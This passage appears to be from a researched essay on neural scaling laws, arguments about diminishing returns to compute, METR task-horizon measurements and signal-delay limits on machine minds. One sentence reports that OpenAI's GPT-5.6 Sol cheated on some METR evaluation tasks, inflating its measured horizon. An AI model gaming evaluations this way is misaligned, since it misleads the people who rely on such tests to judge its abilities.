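where A is a constant and α is the exponent. If α is 0.1, multiplying the size by ten always cuts the loss by about 21 percent, whether the network started small or large. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α × log N, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On a chart with logarithmic axes, each equal step to the right multiplies the size by ten, and each step lowers the line by the same amount.

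Error can't always fall to zero, so many versions of the law add a floor, E, that remains however large the network gets, giving L = E + A × N^(−α). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the line is then straight only after subtracting the floor, and a chart of the total loss bends and levels off. The textbook treats the law as a local description of the data because experiments under different conditions give different slopes.

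### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Researchers found power laws relating error to the amount of training data as early as 1993, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported the version for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power of each resource, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for the amount of text and 0.050 for training compute. Each exponent applies when the other resources are plentiful, and the one for compute assumes that developers use it in the best way.

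Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 5 percent, but the trend held over six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. Networks with the same number of parameters had losses within a few percent of each other, even when their ratios of width to depth differed by a factor of 40. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

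Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with a floor and separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The floor of 1.69 represents the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because even someone who knew everything about a language couldn't be sure how a stranger's sentence would continue. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training.

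The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test its results, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Network | Floor | Size term | Training term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| Ten times the tokens | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| Ten times both | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

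Multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the size term by a factor of about 2.2 but lowers the total loss by only 2 percent, because the size term was already small and the floor stays the same.

The two teams disagreed about how to use extra compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, which gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher, a model with four times as many parameters and about the same training compute. So parameter count alone is a poor guide to a network's performance, even among networks of the same design.

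Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the 2020 experiments, which used one fixed training schedule for every network and so made short training runs look worse than they were. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) later traced it to how researchers count parameters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, they could reproduce either answer by including or leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, whose share of the total falls from large in small networks to negligible in large ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many developers now deliberately train small networks for much longer than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends, because a small network is cheaper to run afterwards.

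### What it takes to halve the error

The two formulas differ greatly on how much compute it takes to halve the error. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss can't halve, because half of 1.94 is well below the floor. Only the reducible part, the 0.25 above the floor, can halve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives a rule for combining the two exponents when developers divide compute between size and training in the best proportion. The combined exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

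| What halves | Resource | Exponent | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters | 0.076 | About 9,000 times |
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Training tokens | 0.095 | About 1,500 times |
| Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Training compute | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Size term, Hoffmann and colleagues | Parameters | 0.34 | 7.7 times |
| Training term, Hoffmann and colleagues | Training tokens | 0.28 | 12 times |
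| Reducible loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Training compute | 0.15 | About 90 times |

The millionfold figure therefore depends on treating all of the loss as removable. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested a power law without a floor on Pythia, a set of openly published language models. The predicted loss for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, was 0.50 too low, twice the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss. Adding a floor cut the error in predicting larger models' scores on one language test from 22 percent to 6 percent.

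But nobody has measured the floor directly. It is the constant that makes the curve fit best, and small changes to it matter. If the floor were 1.5, Chinchilla would have 0.44 left to remove instead of 0.25. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 work from a partly reconstructed dataset, challenges the margins of error that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Barkeshli and colleagues think the formula often fits badly and lacks theoretical support, and they prefer to estimate the loss without assuming any formula.

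### Poor but predictable scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for pessimism about scaling in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought. He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th power and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often count a problem as tractable if its requirements grow as a fixed power of its size rather than exponentially. Ord points out that the powers they meet are rarely above three, and thinks that a problem with powers of 11 to 20 would rarely be considered tractable. He also thinks the famous charts hide how fast the requirements grow, because their axes are logarithmic and have been rescaled so that each line runs from corner to corner.

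Ord finds the same pattern outside the loss curves. When OpenAI released its o1 model, it published a chart showing that accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Equal gains in accuracy therefore took exponentially more compute. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the training compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, for clearly noticeable improvements. Better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by about three each year, but in his view they don't change the shape of the curve. Combined with a fourfold annual increase in compute, they make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year. At that pace, a millionfold increase would take less than six years, though the spending it requires can't grow so fast for long.

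On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said that developers had halved the error by using a million times as much compute. Halving it again would take another millionfold increase, he said, and a third halving is "probably" out of reach.

Ord also argues that the 2022 results make matters worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line, so improvement takes more compute than a power law predicts. This doesn't add much to his case, because a plot of total loss bends this way under any law with a floor, even if the reducible part follows a perfect power law. On the 2022 formula, each 70-fold increase in compute would nearly halve the reducible loss, provided that developers divided it well between size and training. Ord is right that the total barely moves, but that is partly because text is never fully predictable, which is not evidence of how hard it is to improve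 a network.

Ord argues that the heads of AI companies found these laws so exciting because there was a great deal of room to spend more. Even if the next model needed thousands of times more compute than any earlier experiment, a large company could pay for it, and a system able to replace much of human labour would be worth the money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a related reason. The exponents are small, but the laws hold over such a wide range that a developer can train a few cheap networks and predict how a very expensive one will perform. Ord summarises the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

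His argument is about efficiency, and premise 3 of the headroom argument requires only that gains continue. The toy model of brain size shows how much room weak returns can leave. Suppose ability were the reciprocal of the loss, and loss fell with parameter count according to the 2020 exponent of 0.076. If each unit of size needed a thousandth of the resources, the best size would grow about 1,800-fold. The resulting gain in ability would be about 7.7 times the gain from a 3.5-fold increase in size, which is roughly the difference between chimpanzee and human brains. The figure in the logarithmic case was 5.5. But a 3.5-fold increase in parameters raises this measure of ability by only 10 percent, so 7.7 times that gain is still small unless lower loss brings a disproportionate gain in ability.

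Ord also thinks the inefficiency of current methods is a reason to expect better ones. People become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, so a learning method with much stronger returns must be possible. If so, the power law limits today's networks but is weak evidence of how intelligent machines could become.

### Why the law holds

Researchers have not agreed on why loss follows a power law. If they knew, they could say how far the pattern is likely to continue. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three explanations and describes the causes as poorly understood.

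*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) relates the exponent of the power law to d, the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. A network with more parameters can divide the range of inputs into smaller regions and make a separate simple prediction in each. Halving the width of every region takes twice as many regions if the inputs vary in one way, four times as many if they vary in two, and 2^d times as many in general. The exponent is therefore inversely proportional to d, so it is small for complicated data. In idealised experiments, where one network learned to imitate another, the exponent was close to 4/d. The match was less clear on standard sets of images.

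This explanation gives no reason for gains to stop at the human level or to speed up, since the exponent depends on the data and not on the network's size. Bahri and colleagues describe a second case, in which the network grows but the amount of data stays fixed. A very large network's loss then approaches a limit set by the data, and the gap to that limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width, so enlarging the network alone soon brings little improvement.

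The theory is hard to apply to language. If the exponent for text is 4/d, then 0.076 implies that text varies in about 53 ways, while 0.34 implies about 12. Researchers can't tell which is right until they settle the dispute about the floor. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also says it is unclear how such theories carry over to large language models.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a different explanation. They suppose that a network learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that it either has or lacks each one. Continuing a sequence of numbers is an example. Some quanta are needed far more often than others to predict text, and a network does best to learn the most useful ones first. If the k-th most common quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), then the quanta beyond the n-th account for a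 share of the text proportional to n^−α. The reducible loss of a network with room for n quanta is also proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and reducible loss follows a power law with exponent α.

With the team's measured exponent of 0.083, doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills but cuts the reducible loss by only 6 percent, because the new skills are rarely useful for predicting ordinary text. On this theory, the falling loss and the growing number of skills are two descriptions of the same process, though the growth in skills looks much more impressive.

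The team tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly at a particular size, and the average over all subtasks was a smooth power law. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Six of seven Pythia models followed a power law, but the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, broke the trend, so the team left it out of the fit. They then grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters the smallest model relied on to predict them. The theory implies that group sizes should fall with an exponent of about 1.08, and the team measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On most tokens, the loss fell gradually over several model sizes rather than all at once. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces probably their riskiest. A later extension, *Neural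 Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), describes networks that learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

Barkeshli and colleagues found a more basic problem when they trained small transformers to predict random walks, paths that move between points on a network of about 8,000 by choosing each step at random. Neither the paths nor the network of points contained a power law, yet the loss followed one closely. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data doesn't contain the one that the quantization model requires. As the team trained on simpler and simpler imitations of language, the exponent for parameters changed steadily while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The law seems to be a general feature of how these neural networks learn, so finding one doesn't show that a network is acquiring skills or anything resembling understanding.

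### Beyond the measured range

The most quoted fits stop far below the size of the largest networks. Kaplan and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues later went up to 16 billion, when a model with 530 billion already existed. Chinchilla was a successful test beyond the range of the Hoffmann fit, but it tested the advice on how to divide compute between network size and training data more than it tested the formula for loss.

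The formulas diverge widely when extended to much larger networks. With unlimited training text, the 2020 formula gives a loss of 2.3 for a network with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.0 for one with 100 trillion. The 2022 formula gives 2.0 and 1.7. The two teams used different text, so the changes in loss are comparable but the levels aren't. The 2020 formula predicts that most of the possible improvement is still to come, while the 2022 formula predicts that a network of 1.5 billion parameters is already only about 0.3 above the lowest possible loss.

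Work from 2026 mostly concerns small networks. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds that the laws hold even for networks with a few million parameters if researchers tune the training carefully, but it reviews earlier findings that estimates from small networks are unreliable and hard to reproduce. Barkeshli and colleagues used networks of only two layers, but they also compared the power law with an exponential curve, which would approach the floor much faster. The power law nearly always fitted 5 to 100 times better. It is therefore safer to assume gradual improvement than a sudden halt when extrapolating, at least for networks like theirs.

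The supply of training text is a further constraint. The 2022 formula assumes that a network is trained on each passage once. A developer who runs out of new text has to reuse old text, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes formulas in which the benefit of repetition levels off.

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord says he is neutral on whether the laws will keep holding. Even if they do, he thinks that adding compute to this stage of training is becoming a less effective way to make systems more useful, partly because high-quality text is scarce. He expects appreciable slowing from 2027, and thinks that the boost AI progress has had from extra compute since 2020 may halve. This forecast is about usefulness and spending, and could come true even if loss keeps following the same curve.

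### Parameters and synapses

People often judge how much larger networks can grow by comparing them with brains. In his chess example, Yudkowsky estimates that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. The 530-billion-parameter model of 2022 had about 1/190 as many parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also mention the Switch Transformer, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, but that type of network uses only some of them for each token.

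The 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 1.72 for a network with 100 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. The network's reducible loss would be nearly nine tenths lower than Chinchilla's. Training it would take 2 quadrillion tokens and about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 60,000 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. The engineering obstacles to building it are severe.

But matching the number of synapses has no special significance. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed after training, while a synapse changes with recent activity and the chemistry around it, so one synapse may be equivalent to several parameters. Machines also run much faster than neurons.

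The larger difference is in how brains learn. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 30 years would hear about 220 million, or one word for every 450,000 synapses. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens for each parameter. People also learn from seeing and doing, but by the standards of the 2022 formula, a human brain is an enormous network with almost no training, and such a network should perform worst. Brains evidently learn in a way that these laws don't describe. So the laws can't show how a machine with as many connections as a brain would compare with a person, or what a better way of learning would achieve with the same amount of computing.

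## Whether lower prediction error means higher ability

The power laws describe how prediction error falls as networks grow, but developers want networks that write working programs and give correct answers. Anyone who cites the laws as evidence of diminishing returns in intelligence assumes that a small drop in error brings only a small gain in ability. Whether it does depends on the task and, to a surprising extent, on the scale researchers use to measure ability.

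### How errors compound

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a program gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of a step that succeeds 95 percent of the time. Twenty such steps all succeed only 36 percent of the time. A program with a 5 percent error rate has an even chance of finishing about 14 steps. At a 1 percent error rate, it has the same chance of finishing about 69 steps, and at 0.1 percent, about 693. Improving from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step therefore makes tasks about ten times as long feasible, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test.

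The same arithmetic applies to prediction, because a language model's probability for a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token. By the 2022 formula, giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters would lower its loss by only about 2 percent, or 0.045 per token. Over 100 tokens, that would multiply the probability it gives to the actual text by about 90.

Real tasks don't fit this simple picture. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures, most tasks would have had mixed results. Many failures therefore seem to come from things the model can't do at all,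 which making fewer slips would not fix.

Loss can also be a poor guide to ability because it is an average over every token. Most tokens in ordinary text matter little, while a few determine whether a proof is valid or a program runs. A network could lower its loss by learning the habits of one website's writers without getting better at anything useful. It could also learn a rare but valuable skill while its loss barely fell, as the quantization model implies. Researchers therefore have to measure ability directly.

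### Linear gains from exponential compute

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, where researchers have measured computers' performance for decades. In each field, every tenfold increase in computing power went with roughly the same gain in performance.

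| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the compute | Data points | Share of variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather | Average error of three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 | 87% |
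| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Performance therefore improves linearly only while computing power grows exponentially. The average error of the US weather agency's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. The agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

The evidence is much thinner in some fields than in others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the computing power for only five programs, one of them by a rough estimate. They had meant to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked wrong. The figure for the fourth, BP, also depends on how they allowed for the easy sites running out, which lowered the success rate by about 14 percentage points a year.

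A bigger problem is that programming methods improved over the same decades as hardware, so a chart of chess ratings against computing power makes hardware look responsible for much of what programmers achieved. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the algorithmic changes needed to exploit faster machines. They cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. The best figure for hardware alone may be the one Deep Blue's engineers used for planning, a gain of 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed.

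In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses these results to dispute the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that on almost any measure, exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance. If so, intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. He invites anyone who objects to his measures of performance to supply others that show exponential gains.

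Like Ord's case about efficiency, Thorstad's argument is compatible with large headroom, but it bears on how quickly and cheaply anyone could use it.

### What counts as linear

Thorstad's argument needs a scale on which to call growth linear, and the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player who is rated d points above an opponent has odds of

10^(d/400)

to one of winning, if each draw counts as half a win. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The next table takes two equally strong chess programs and gives one of them more computing power, using the 242-point figure.

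| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80 |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5 |

All three measures describe the same games. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of Elo points and multiplies the odds by four, but raises the score by less each time. The Elo points support Thorstad, the odds make the gains look exponential, and the score makes it look as if the gains have almost run out.

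Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to their data. The exponents were between 0.02 and 0.11, far below the 0.25 to 0.4 that economists estimate for the effect of physical capital on national output. This comparison means little for chess and Go, because an Elo rating has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the exponent but not the result of any game. If performance is measured by the odds of winning, the exponent for chess is about 0.6, above the range for capital. Returns still diminish, since doubling the computing power improves the odds by only about half, but far more slowly than an exponent of 0.05 suggests.

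Changing the scale doesn't always make the gains look better. On the lines fitted to the weather data, at about the computing power of 2017, forecasting one day further ahead added roughly half a degree to the error. Ten times the computing power therefore let forecasters predict about two thirds of a day further ahead with the same accuracy. Each tenfold increase brings a fixed gain, whether it is measured in degrees or in days.

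### Two measures of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Language models raise the same problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. It has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, using human time as the unit, not how long a model can work on its own.

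A 24-point rise in Epoch's index and a 61-fold increase in the time horizon can both be right if each doubling of the horizon adds about four points to the index. The index would then rise in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially, much as a steady rise in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of winning.

The size of the increase also depends on which tasks METR includes. On its earlier set of 170 tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 138 minutes, about a 26-fold increase. After METR removed 15 tasks and added 73, the increase was 61-fold. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

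The time horizon is the sort of measure Thorstad asked for. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. On Ord's figures, that is faster than the fourfold annual growth in training compute, though slower than the twelvefold growth in compute and algorithms combined. By this measure, Thorstad's claim that performance grows more slowly than computing power is wrong, at least for the past few years. But better methods account for part of the growth, so the trend isn't evidence that more compute alone would improve performance this quickly.

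The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a machine. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell in the easier range, so the 61-fold figure exaggerates the progress. Growth by the same factor since then represents more progress.

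Curve-fitting can make a better model look worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. METR (2026) recalculated it as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, when it had actually failed some. The horizon fell to nine hours because removing those odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

### Size or method

OpenAI changed much more than the size of the network between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the gain from one to the other does not measure the returns to size. The clearest public test of size was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and described as its largest model. Many users liked its writing and general knowledge, but smaller models that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step clearly beat it at mathematics. Epoch judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although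 GPT-5 was the more capable model.

This is consistent with the scaling laws, which predict only a small drop in loss for each large increase in compute, so a modest improvement is roughly what one would expect. But it does show that developers found cheaper ways to add ability than making networks larger. Ord's threefold annual saving from better algorithms compounds to about 14-fold over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

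Much of the recent gain in ability comes from reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, and adjusts the parameters to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. Models trained this way can also make good use of extra time to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compared the returns to these two uses of compute, mainly using OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the score on a school mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take about a 10,000-fold increase. Results for o3, a later model, are consistent with this, as its score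 rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold range of reinforcement learning.

The choice of scale matters here too. When a model's score rises from 20 to 80 percent, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed rises 16-fold. On that measure, the returns follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.6 for thinking time and 0.3 for reinforcement learning. The exponent for thinking time is close to the one for chess odds, and chess programs also use extra computing power to look further ahead. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes thinking time look like a fairly good use of computing power.

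Each new generation of GPT models gained ability from about 100 times more compute in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ord then estimated that matching this gain would take about 1,000 times more thinking time or a million times more reinforcement learning. He concluded that reinforcement learning had seemed to need little compute only because developers started with so little of it. In his example, a tenfold increase might raise the total compute for training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. A further millionfold increase would require five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing one and five years of the world's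 electricity.

In October 2025, Ord therefore expected perhaps one more cheap jump in reasoning ability. After that, developers would have to rely mainly on thinking time, which costs money every time someone uses the model. He regards this as giving a model longer to solve a problem, not as making it more intelligent. That distinction is hard to maintain, since a chess program that examines more positions plays better, and few people would say it had only been given more time. His estimates are also rough, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and he inferred how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5 from its performance.

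### The record since GPT-5

Progress did not slow in the year after Ord's essay, at least at Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from August to October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their own work.

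If METR is right, this is strong evidence that better methods can keep adding ability even if returns to size are poor. It doesn't contradict Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning, because the extra progress did not come from using compute faster. But the public can't check the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published report. METR also warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, concedes that the results for public models alone could be read as one sudden jump with no other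 change of pace.

METR's measure had reached its limits by then. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

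For anyone who wants to hand work to a model, its reliability matters as much as the length of the tasks it can do. METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. If random slips caused all failures, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For the models that Metavert lists, it is between a quarter and a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent. Models that can do many long tasks still cannot do some short ones, which again suggests that making fewer slips would not be enough.

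In November 2026, METR researchers added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

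Reinforcement learning may explain part of this difference. It works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, and a computer can't check whether a new research direction is good. If so, the rapid gains in mathematics and programming are a poor guide to how fast models will improve at work where success is slow to appear or hard to define.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same is true of ordinary work inside AI companies. In the data he uses from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, models complete far shorter tasks than METR's horizons suggest, and the gap is widening. At 80 percent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. METR's own research is consistent with this, since its agents did worse on messier tasks and when people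 judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Staff may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

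## Signal delay and the size of a single mind

Even if larger networks and better training keep adding ability, the headroom argument still needs premise 4, that no other limit holds machines to just above the human level. Signal delay limits both brains and machines. Nothing travels faster than light, so signals between the parts of any thinking system take time, and they take longer the further apart the parts are.

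Signal delay matters when one part of a system needs another part's result before it can take its next step. If a calculation has to pass back and forth between two components a hundred times, and each round trip takes a thousandth of a second, the calculation takes at least a tenth of a second, however fast the components are. A builder can keep adding components, but those too far away to reply in time can't contribute to the current step. If a single integrated mind is defined as a system whose parts can all exchange signals within one step of thought, then delay limits its size, and the limit gets tighter as the steps get shorter.

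### Bostrom's calculation

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom allows 10 milliseconds for a signal to travel between any two elements and back, about the interval between spikes in a neuron firing 100 times a second. That leaves 5 milliseconds each way. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second, so a biological mind that meets this condition can be at most 0.6 metres across. A sphere of that width has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres (π/6 × 0.6³), more than 80 times the volume of a human brain.

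Bostrom estimates that an electronic system could be as large as 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 kilometres across, so a signal would have to travel at 0.7 times the speed of light to cross it in 5 milliseconds. At full light speed, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom probably allowed for signals in real cables travelling slower than light in a vacuum. By either figure, the electronic mind could be more than a billion billion times larger in volume than the biological one.

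### Trading size for speed

These figures assume that the electronic mind thinks no faster than a person does, but speed is one of the main advantages that writers claim for machines. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster. Their estimate starts from the switching rate of transistors, which is at least ten million times that of neurons. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies then supposes that a machine needs 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one neural spike, because the strength of the spike might depend on a long series of interactions along its path. Dividing ten million by 1,000 gives 10,000. The number of transistors for each neuron doesn't affect the result, since transistors can work in parallel.

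Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a lower bound on what physics permits, not as a prediction of what a full simulation of a neuron would take. It covers the transmission of a spike but not the neuron's "decision" to fire. They would be surprised if the decision needed well over 1,000 steps in series, but they acknowledge that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors it would take.

The estimate also leaves out the time that signals spend travelling between switches. At 10,000 times human speed, 10 milliseconds of thinking takes one microsecond of real time, and light covers 300 metres in a microsecond. A machine could therefore keep to Bostrom's allowance only if it were no more than 150 metres across, about the size of a large building. In general, the greatest width is

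D = v × T / (2s)

where v is the speed of the signals, T is the round trip allowed in thinking time, and s is how many times faster than a human the machine thinks. The table uses light speed and 10 milliseconds.

| Speed compared with a human | Real time for 10 ms of thinking | Greatest width | Volume, in human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 100 times | 100 microseconds | 15 km | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
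| 10,000 times | 1 microsecond | 150 m | 1.4 billion |
| 1 million times | 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 m | 1,400 |
| 10 million times | 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 1.4 |

The last row uses the full ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed, as if one transistor switching could do the work of one neuron's spike. A mind that fast could be no larger than a human brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's remark that a simulated brain running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Such a mind would have to fit into a space 1.5 metres wide.

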